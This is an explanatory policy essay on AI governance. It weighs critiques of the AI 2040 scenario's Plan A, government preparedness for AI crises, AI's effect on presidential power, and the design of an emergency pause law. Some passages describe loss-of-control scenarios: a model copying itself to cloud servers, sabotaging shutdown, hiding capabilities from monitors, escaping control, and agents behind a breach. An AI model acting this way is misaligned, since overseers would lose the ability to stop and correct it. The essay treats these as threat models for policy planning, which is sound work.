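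Kokotajlo's revised odds suggest that the intermediate outcomes deserve attention. After the Hugging Face break-in, he lowered Plan D by ten points but raised Plan A by only three, so the other seven must have gone to other outcomes. He told Lawfare in early August that he was also encouraged by the statement from AI company employees, which he said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed. About six weeks later, Trump refused to back a coordinated slowdown.

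Mowshowitz argues more broadly that whatever happens with AI will include many events that looked unlikely beforehand, so a scenario with no unlikely events is itself hard to believe. He also thinks that political deals often look hopeless until somebody signs them. Alexander adds the economist Milton Friedman's point that real political change happens in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes it.

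These are good reasons to write a plan before anyone wants it, but they don't show that a crisis would lead a president to choose Plan A, because a crisis also makes bad drastic policies easier to adopt. A reader of the launch post argued that if AI dominated an election and voters disliked AI companies, the candidate with the simplest answer would win, and that answer would be for the government to take over the companies. The reader pointed out that the United States once banned alcohol. *AI 2040* does have a president combine the companies into one project under Plan B, but to fight China rather than to satisfy angry voters.

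### Which parts of Plan A do its authors want?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, published his criticism, "Selective Optimism," to accompany the launch of *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project had employed him as a part-time consultant for a year, mostly to criticize and improve the scenario. It also paid him to write up his remaining objections, but didn't review the piece before he published it. Ngo warned readers not to treat him as fully unbiased.

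Ngo calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast and argues that readers can't separate what the authors want from what they expect. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and governments hand over control in 2040. Ngo would want a far slower handover, because most people couldn't understand and consent to the change in that time. The authors might agree but think that nothing slower is achievable, or they might like the pace. Readers can't tell which, because the scenario leaves out both undesirable and unachievable futures.

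The authors' later remarks mostly prove him right. According to Mowshowitz, they too would prefer a slower handover. Alexander says the AIs in the scenario start an intelligence explosion soon after the handover "just for narrative flow," and that if they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should wait. The authors also seem to disagree about which parts of the plan are essential. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that total research transparency, under which companies publish their research and training methods, was "in some sense, the foundation of the deal." In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who led the scenario, said the plan could work with weaker transparency.

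Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. The project's team has also said that it wishes it had separated them better, but that the problem is inherent in the format. The supplement helps only those who read it, and many busy officials won't.

Ngo also argues that choosing how optimistic to be is a political act. If the authors reject a longer slowdown because governments would never accept it, they make it a little harder for anyone else to propose one. They also describe progress during their own slowdown as "five centuries in five years", a pace Ngo thinks almost nobody wants. Opponents of a longer slowdown could then say that even safety advocates favor rapid change.

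There is some evidence of this effect. Axios reported at the launch that the researchers believe people can't stave off superintelligence, only slow it down. Officials who read that wouldn't learn that *AI 2040* also describes a shutdown, or that its authors think a shutdown might even be better. But anyone who proposes a policy has to guess what governments might accept, and Ngo's argument is a reason to state that guess rather than avoid making it.

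Ngo also advised the authors to remove every date after the deal with China, since nobody can predict how fast alignment research will go. Mowshowitz thinks critics would then have mocked them for leaving out the dates. Mowshowitz has the better case, because dates let a critic check whether the steps fit together, as Friedman did when he questioned the three years allotted to tracking down the world's chips.

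### Do leaders worry more about China or about politics at home?

Ngo also expects AI to disrupt politics inside both the United States and China well before anyone builds superintelligence. Republicans already fear that AI companies will censor them as they think social media companies did, and Democrats fear the power of technology executives such as Elon Musk. Chinese leaders fear losing control of their population. If leaders care more about threats to their power at home than about the global balance of power, they will be cautious with AI, and "race" will be a poor description of their behavior. Ngo worries that safety advocates help to cause a race by talking about one.

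As evidence, he says the United States never competed with the Soviet Union as hard as it could have, because domestic conflicts over things like civil rights and the Vietnam War held it back. A commenter asked whether he was counting Vietnam as a domestic issue. The war caused bitter conflict at home, but the United States fought it because of the rivalry with communism. In the late 1960s the country was also spending roughly 9% of its national output on defense, so the rivalry shaped much of its policy, though not all.

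According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replied that people in Washington already talk about a race with China and that a plan has to acknowledge this. Mowshowitz agrees, though he has always disliked the framing. Kokotajlo conceded more, telling Lawfare that he and his co-authors wanted to start from what policymakers already believed, but that Ngo might be right to reject the premise because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything.

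The events of 2026 partly support each side. Competition with China mostly served as a reason for leaving companies alone. Trump cited it when he canceled the AI order in May, and it was reportedly why he refused a slowdown in September. But domestic disputes drove much of what the government did, including the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic and the campaign against state AI laws.

Domestic politics may matter even more by the next presidential election. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicts that candidates opposed to AI will emerge in both parties, each strengthening the backlash. That would support Ngo's view that domestic politics will shape AI policy, but not his expectation that the main fight will be between Republicans and Democrats.

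The weakest step in Ngo's argument is the inference that fear will make politicians cautious about AI. A politician who fears an AI company may want to punish it, take it over or make it change sides, and none of these necessarily slows AI. When Hegseth confronted Anthropic, he wanted fewer restrictions on how the military could use Claude. A leader who feels threatened at home may also want powerful AI more, to stay in office.

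Ngo's practical advice is stronger than his prediction. He thinks an agreement with China would last longer if it built on existing domestic regulation, and that leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to consolidate power at home. Kokotajlo now agrees that serious domestic rules would probably have to come first. Such rules would also be useful without an agreement, unlike a plan to exchange inspectors.

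### How much depends on a sharp takeoff?

Ngo suspects that the authors underrate his other criticisms because they expect superintelligence so soon. He thinks they too readily accept the idea of a sharp takeoff, a sudden steep rise in AI capabilities, though he doesn't rule one out. He argues that AI's test results have improved astonishingly fast over the past decade while its effects on the world have been underwhelming, so anyone who expects a sudden jump in AI's power should explain why the next decade will be different. He guesses that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will matter about as much to world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does today.

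He offers several possible explanations for the gap. AI models may rely more on memorization than people do, so they may do worse on unfamiliar work than their test scores suggest. Some steps in putting AI to use may remain slow and delay the rest. His favorite explanation is that having many clever workers doesn't always produce progress. Psychology has many brilliant researchers, but many of its published findings were not reproduced when others repeated the experiments.

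Kokotajlo rejected the charge that his team had been uncritical. He has published forecasts about AI since 2021, and he says he overestimated AI-powered persuasion but underestimated AI companies' revenue. He also disagreed with Ngo about what counts as an effect on the world. AI already speeds up research inside AI companies, and Kokotajlo thinks this may be its most important effect.

Later results have weakened one part of Ngo's case. He wrote in July 2026 that people shown today's AI test scores 10 or 20 years ago might have expected far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, and that none had occurred. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Ngo could answer that proofs don't give AI companies political power. His argument still applies to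 the wider economy, but it is weaker for AI research, where METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

If Ngo is right about the pace, the case for Plan A becomes much weaker. Mowshowitz agrees that adopting anything so disruptive would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Slower economic growth alone would weaken that case less, because a government could face dangerous models long before most businesses had learned to use them.

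### One plan or many adjustments?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, listed nine objections to Plan A. The one most relevant to leaders is that he distrusts any big plan worked out in advance. He argues that a sensible government strategy leaves options open, whereas a step-by-step plan for something as broad as AI and the economy fixes too much before anyone has learned from experience. Societies have usually handled new technology by trial and error, with many people adjusting as they go. Krier makes exceptions for a few narrow risks, such as biological weapons. He also says that if developers had paused at GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, researchers would understand AI much less well today.

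Krier's employer would lose a great deal under Plan A, which he acknowledged when he jokingly called himself "an evil lab employee." His other objections include a fear of what governments would do with so much control.

In its response, the AI Futures Project called Plan A "extremely iterative." The plan would give researchers about ten more years to experiment and let governments try different rules before anyone built superintelligence. The project also quoted Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. The invasion of Normandy did not go as the Allies had planned, but nobody could have coordinated it without the plans. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who want to muddle through should describe how that would go, and suggested it might look like *AI 2027*.

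Krier and the project are partly talking about different stages. To enter Plan A, governments would have to stop training, admit inspectors and start building data centers that a rival can switch off, all before anyone had tried such an arrangement. A commenter similarly argued that compulsory transparency might help regulators learn later but is a very big change to make at the start. Once in the agreement, governments would have far more room for trial and error than they have now.

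How much room they need depends on how fast AI advances. Suppose a government learns by writing a rule, seeing what happens and revising it, and each round takes 17 months, as the rule on investment in Chinese AI did. Lifland's median estimate of the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over is about one year in a race, which is too short for a single round, and about six years under Plan A, which is enough for four. If the same change took 20 years without any agreement, as someone with Krier's expectations might think possible, the government would have time for 14 rounds and wouldn't need Plan A.

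Larsen thinks the real disagreement is over whether AI much smarter than people is possible at all. That explains some of the disagreement, but one commenter who expects superintelligence was still skeptical of Plan A. Someone can also expect very capable AI and doubt that governments would use new powers well. Larsen accepted that greater government involvement in AI would be a downside of the plan if it were predictably bad.

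The project was less fair when it said Krier was in practice advocating something like Plan D, the race. He wrote that carefully designed regulation could be "effective and desirable" and that governments could demand a lot more transparency from AI companies. That position sounds closer to a mild form of Plan C+.

Mowshowitz calls muddling through "a really dumb strategy" and argues that somebody has to steer the transition, whether governments or private people and companies. If nobody does, he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AIs, because anyone who refuses will lose to competitors who don't, and he expects the AIs to end up in charge without having to fight. He concedes that a mostly hands-off approach has worked well in the past.

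This argument shows that leaving AI alone is also a choice with consequences. But Krier can oppose a single plan and still want AI to be steered, because governments, companies and customers can each control part of it at the same time. The need for steering also doesn't show that a president can do it. If the American government decided tomorrow that it must control how companies train models, it would still lack the statute, tests and inspectors to do so.

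### How has AI 2027 done on governments so far?

*AI 2027* gives critics something firmer to check, because Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, compares its style to a thriller. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he quotes a passage in which "The President is troubled" because politicians are used to flattery and betrayal, and the AIs might be doing the same. In this passage, one person's state of mind stands for the judgment of a whole government. In the slowdown ending, the President's order closes five rival projects at once, as *SE Gyges' Response to AI 2027* notes, and the story includes no lawsuit that could stop it.

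Krier says that the scenario contained many wrong predictions and wrong theories of government, and that its supporters are selective about how they judge its political record. The authors have published a detailed assessment, but it says little about politics. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) mostly covers measures such as test scores, revenue and computing power. That isn't necessarily evasive, since the scenario's entries for 2025 barely mention what governments do. The predictions for 2026 and 2027 allow a better comparison:

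| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China starts to nationalize AI research, and its companies begin pooling researchers and computing power. | Mid-2026 | No public sign of this. Leading Chinese companies still compete, and officials are working on a national AI law. |
| The Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the leading company, but bureaucracy slows the work. | Late 2026 | The Pentagon did buy AI from leading companies. Its dispute with Anthropic was public and went to two courts. |
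| The White House draws closer to the leading company. | Early 2027 | Too early to judge. In 2026 the government fought one leading company, delayed another's model and signed a voluntary accord with six. |
| A committee of officials and executives can stop the use of the most advanced model. | October 2027 | Too early to judge. No such committee exists, and the Super Intelligence Force has no new powers over companies. |

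*AI 2027* therefore underestimated how soon the US government would act. In the scenario, the government mostly watches until 2027, but the real one forced two models off the market in June 2026. *AI 2027* seems to have been further off about how the government would act. Its White House gets steadily more involved with one company, whereas the real one changed direction within weeks and fought one of the leading companies. Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable." Officials in the scenario do worry about what a powerful model could do in cyberwarfare, but the resemblance doesn't go much further.

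The authors also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They put the actual lead at zero to two months. With a lead that short, a committee inside one company would have much less control.

1a3orn also criticizes the assumption that leaders will come to see AI roughly as the authors do, and says that forecasts based on it have been less accurate than 1a3orn's own. So far the evidence is mixed. Trump uses the word "superintelligence" for any AI, but the warning in *Qiushi* is close to what the authors expected Chinese leaders to recognize eventually.

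Other forecasters have also had trouble predicting what governments would do. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, thought in 2025 that superhuman coding AI would arrive later than *AI 2027* predicted, partly because governments would intervene. A year later it found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Governments did intervene in 2026, but without visibly slowing AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* found growing involvement by national security agencies but no such project, and left the prediction open.

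The most direct test of *AI 2027* will be whether, by October 2027, a government committee has the power to pause or slow AI and an AI company obeys it. If both happen, *AI 2027* will have been right about something that most of its critics consider naive. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a rival forecast, says that no such committee will exist that year. On the evidence of 2026, the rival forecast looks more likely to be correct.

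## Can governments prepare to act fast without making a president too powerful?

A president with clear power to stop an AI company could use that power to prevent a disaster or to punish the company for criticizing the government. Courts, legal gaps and slow agencies hinder both uses.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the red stop button beside an escalator carries the same two risks. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But because anyone can press the button, someone could also stop the escalator for no reason and injure the people on it.

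US law doesn't settle who may order an AI system to be stopped. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may restart.

### Preparing without deciding

Governments could prepare now and decide later whether to restrict AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being ready to regulate. AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and competent institutions take years to build. With so much at stake, Winter and Bullock think a measure can be worth paying for even if it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

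Much of Winter and Bullock's program concerns information. Companies would report safety tests and security measures to the government in confidence. They estimate that Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock would also protect any employee who warns the government of a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. California's frontier AI law gives that protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks.

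They also want a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. And they want rules that an agency can update. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind DeepSeek-R1.

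The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates why Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their program. They thought the government was abusing wartime powers to punish Anthropic over a contract, but they also recognized that a president might need to force changes to a model in a real emergency. They prefer abilities that are harder to turn against citizens, such as skill at testing models. This is a sensible place to start, but it leaves a president who learns of a dangerous training run with no clear authority to stop it. Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities in even this milder program.

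The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes innovation, discussed the decision in more detail in August 2026, after AI company employees asked for help pacing AI progress. Under its version of pacing, the government would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defenses. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies pacing yet, but it wants CAISI to write the guidelines in advance.

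IFP makes 23 recommendations. They include giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget, and placing some of its staff inside AI companies. IFP also recommends funding ways to check what a data center is doing without reading its secrets, for example by inferring from its electricity use whether it is training a model. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on such technology. In one proposed competition, teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected. Without better tools, governments that wanted a limited slowdown might have to resort to large-scale inspections or switching off data centers.

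One of IFP's criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, which helps explain why it relies on incentives. But a company that expects to win the race may turn them down. IFP thinks the threat of legal action could enforce limits at home, but the government would need a law on which to base that threat.

### Who would do what in a crisis?

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from the emergency and works backwards. Planners can suppose, for example, that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency make the cloud company shut the model down. They don't need to know how likely the event is. Britain's experience shows the danger of preparing mainly for the most likely crisis.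 Influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not account for how people without symptoms would spread Covid.

Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as cutting off a model's computing power. They list 65 capabilities and rate 13 of them against four kinds of scenario: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each capability and scenario, they ask whether the government would need the capability, whether anything could replace it and whether officials could improvise it in time.

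The government would need a capability it couldn't improvise in 62% of the pairs for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two per case, and they call the numbers illustrative. The pattern is plausible, though, because governments already have agencies for epidemics and hacking but none for an AI that resists its developer.

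Their easiest advice to follow is to choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis beforehand. That could save days of argument without giving anyone new powers over companies. The choice is harder when the crisis is a concentration of power, because the president may be the person concentrating it, and an agency that reports to the president would be a poor choice to lead the response.

### Agreeing on the alarm beforehand

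Mengesha and colleagues don't say when a government should act. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested a way to decide. He noticed that people who disagree about *AI 2040* mostly disagree about whether superintelligence is close, which he doesn't know himself. He proposes that both sides choose some alarming events now, such as "super-pandemics" or unemployment above 25%, and agree to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen within a set period. Both sides could accept the deal, since people who are worried about AI expect the events to happen and people who think it will go well don't.

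Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone should expect others to honor it. People have already rushed past several AI developments they used to call red lines. Mengesha and colleagues mention a case that supports him, which is that Anthropic's safety policy now makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take measures Anthropic can verify.

Congress could make the agreement harder to break by writing it into law. In 2011, it similarly scheduled automatic spending cuts to take effect unless the parties reached a budget deal. They didn't, and the cuts began in March 2013 even though both parties disliked them. Congress then loosened the spending limits several times. A law with automatic triggers might therefore start a slowdown that politicians would otherwise avoid, but it couldn't stop them from ending it early.

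Buterin's examples would also come late. US unemployment peaked at just under 15% during the pandemic and last reached about 25% in the Great Depression. A company could automate its research long before that many people lost their jobs. Earlier warning signs, such as the share of research that AI does, would give governments more time, but their meaning would be easier to dispute.

### How AI could strengthen a president

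All these preparations would operate in a government that presidents find hard to control. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could change that. The title refers to the theory that a president must control everything the executive branch does, because the Constitution gives executive power to one person. Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could increase presidential power, and says none of them requires superintelligence.

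The first risk is a permanent emergency. AI gives foreign attackers better tools, so there may always be a threat serious enough to justify emergency powers. The government could keep surveillance in place after setting it up during a two-day attack on the power grid. Presidents already keep emergencies going for a long time, and more than 40 were in force when Rozenshtein spoke in October 2025. He also argued that courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, and mentioned Trump's tariffs as a current use of emergency powers. Four months later the Supreme Court struck those tariffs down, so judges defer less reliably than he suggested.

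AI could also let officials enforce every law against everyone. Congress often sets harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will ignore minor cases, and a system that found every expired visa could end that leniency without any change in the law. The FBI already does part of this, using algorithms to assess thousands of tips a day. But the immigration courts had a backlog of more than three million cases in 2025, and identifying more suspects wouldn't add judges to hear their cases.

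A third danger is propaganda. The First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government itself can say, and AI makes it very cheap to write a different message for every voter. Rozenshtein cites a real system built by a Chinese company, but his American example is a hypothetical scandal set in 2027.

The fourth involves what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box", in which national security secrecy hides AI systems that even their operators can't explain. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that detects an overnight intrusion into the power grid and disables the attacker's networks within three minutes. The president learns of it only later that morning, so both the president and Congress have lost control. The automatic counterattack is hypothetical, but this kind of secrecy is already common. The administration, for example, withheld every page of its AI framework.

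Rozenshtein thinks the fifth mechanism is the most dramatic. Officials could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every government memo. The model would apply the president's likely views even to matters the president had never considered, such as wetlands permits and organic food labels. The closest real case was in early 2025, when DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Meta couldn't have prevented this, because anyone can download Llama.

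Using AI to sort email is still far from using it to run the government. By the time Rozenshtein gave his lecture, federal uses of generative AI had grown ninefold in a year, but he and two colleagues later wrote that AI had "yet to fundamentally transform" the executive branch (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, 2026). Later events support that view. Many agencies were still using Claude months after Trump told them to stop, so he was far from being able to rule through an AI model.

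The danger would grow if AI agents replaced the people who carry out orders. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that officials can refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press. The tax chief who received Nixon's list of enemies locked it in a safe. An agent trained only to obey would have opened investigations into the people on it. Agents might also carry out an order before a judge could intervene.

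In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, imagines a single AI system in the Oval Office that draws on data from across the government. DiNapoli expects the information flowing up to the president to bring a bigger change than the preferences flowing down. A tester's warning could reach the president through fewer people, but the system might also give the president answers he wants to hear. Few legal limits would apply, because most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president does not have to follow.

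Congress could keep AI out of the most sensitive government work by default. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes that Congress designate high-risk uses and prohibit each one until lawmakers approve it. This would slow the government's use of AI without making it harder to restrain an AI company. Rozenshtein suggests a similar requirement but warns that a president can veto the law and that officials who dislike it can interpret it narrowly.

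### Are controls on computing authoritarian?

Some forms of preparation would restrict companies and researchers immediately. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends preserving the option to restrain AI by putting monitoring devices on chips, tracking chip production closely, and limiting research that would help people evade the controls. Plan A includes similar measures.

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarian rule but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which restricts searches. Naam would prefer outside audits and more transparency. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and AI systems likely to act against people.

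Mowshowitz replies that it is unreasonable to put limits on computing in the same category as fascism and communism. Americans already report their incomes to the government, and during Covid they accepted much harsher restrictions without the country becoming authoritarian. He also thinks Naam compares Plan A with a future in which companies race ahead and nothing goes seriously wrong. Mowshowitz agrees that Naam should oppose the plan if he doesn't believe AI will become very dangerous, but says their disagreement is then about how dangerous AI will become, not about freedom.

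Mowshowitz is more convincing about large data centers. Inspecting a building with 10,000 AI chips is more like inspecting a chemical plant than searching someone's home. Naam's objection gets stronger if small computers can run dangerous models, because governments would then have to monitor them too. *The Closing Window* accepts this and concludes that never training such models would be far easier. Limits on research raise free-speech problems whatever the size of the computers. The Covid example also gives Naam's objection a little support, since the national emergency Trump declared in March 2020 lasted until April 2023, long after most restrictions had ended.

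### Designing an emergency pause

In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act. After consulting two other senior officials, the homeland security secretary could order a large AI company to slow or shut down a model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

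The secretary could act only after certain incidents, such as a model unintentionally killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million in damage, sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding a capability from monitors, or escaping control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary who issued the order would be the first to review it, with five days to answer, and would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order. The company could also seek court review within 60 days, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill.

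A law aimed at an intelligence explosion would also need to cover AI companies' internal research. Suppose Congress let the president order a developer to stop training a particular model, and using it for research, for 30 days. Congress could add five safeguards. How much they delayed the pause would depend on whether each one applied before or after it began.

| Safeguard | How it could work | Delay before the pause | Possible cost later |
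|---|---|---|---|
| **Published triggers** | The president can act only after an event listed in the law. | Hours if the event is obvious, days if testers must confirm it | The president can't respond to a danger missing from the list. |
| **Court review** | The pause ends after seven days unless a judge approves it. | None, or up to seven days if the judge must approve first | The government must show a judge its evidence, and the judge may misunderstand it. |
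| **Expiry date** | The pause ends after 30 days and the president can't renew it. | None | A longer danger needs action by Congress. |
| **Automatic vote** | Both chambers must vote on an extension by day 30, without a filibuster. | None, or up to 30 days if Congress must vote first | A deadlock ends a pause that the country still needs. |
| **Inspectors** | Outside experts check the company's compliance and the president's evidence. | None if they already work there, months if the government must hire them | They may become too close to the company or the president. |

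If testers took two days, a judge seven and Congress 30, one after another, the pause would begin on day 39. By then, a capability that doubled every three months would have grown by about a third. If only the trigger had to come first, the pause could begin the same day or within a couple of days. This would be better in an emergency, but a bad order could stop a company's work for a week before a judge ended it. That could do lasting damage if the president chose the week of the company's stock market listing. Congress could discourage such orders without delaying the pause by letting the company recover its losses from the government.

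Past laws suggest how to limit the pause. Under a 1976 law, most national emergencies expire after a year, but many remain in force because presidents can renew them. The law also tells Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, which Congress has mostly ignored. The pause should therefore end unless both chambers vote to extend it. Surveillance law offers a model for court review. The attorney general can begin emergency surveillance of suspected foreign agents immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days.

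Inspectors are harder to protect. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office in 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, as a reader of Bullock's article pointed out. Inspectors who work for the president may therefore hesitate to report that the president's evidence is weak. Congress could have its own Government Accountability Office check the evidence instead. The office could inform lawmakers and judges but couldn't stop the order.

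The choice of triggers would matter most. When the government acted against Anthropic's models in June, it cited a demonstrated way around their safeguards, and Anthropic replied that nobody had shown any harm. The incidents listed in the Kill Switch bill probably wouldn't have covered that case, and they don't include a sudden acceleration in AI research that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Congress could add a trigger for that, such as AI completing more than a certain share of a company's research without close supervision. Officials would need regular reports from companies to know when this had happened, so the trigger depends on the preparations that Winter and Bullock recommend.

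The law should also state what a company must do to resume. In June, Anthropic got its models back after it trained a filter that blocked the known way around their safeguards, but no published rule had established that this would be enough. Without such a rule, a president who wanted to favor one company could keep changing the conditions for its rivals. For the same reason, an order should apply to every model that meets the same trigger, even if officials need another day or two to identify them all.

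Legal authority to act fast won't help if nobody knows which system to stop. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until four days later. Perez therefore wants developers to maintain a working stop mechanism at every point where someone could halt an AI agent. He also studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where somebody could in principle have stopped an AI agent, they mostly lacked the technical ability rather than the legal authority.

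Unlike the other safeguards, an expiry date lets the company resume on day 31 without anyone's permission. But it applies only to an order, so a president could still ask the company to stay paused longer, and a company that feared for its government contracts might agree. OpenAI agreed when the administration asked it to delay GPT-5.6.
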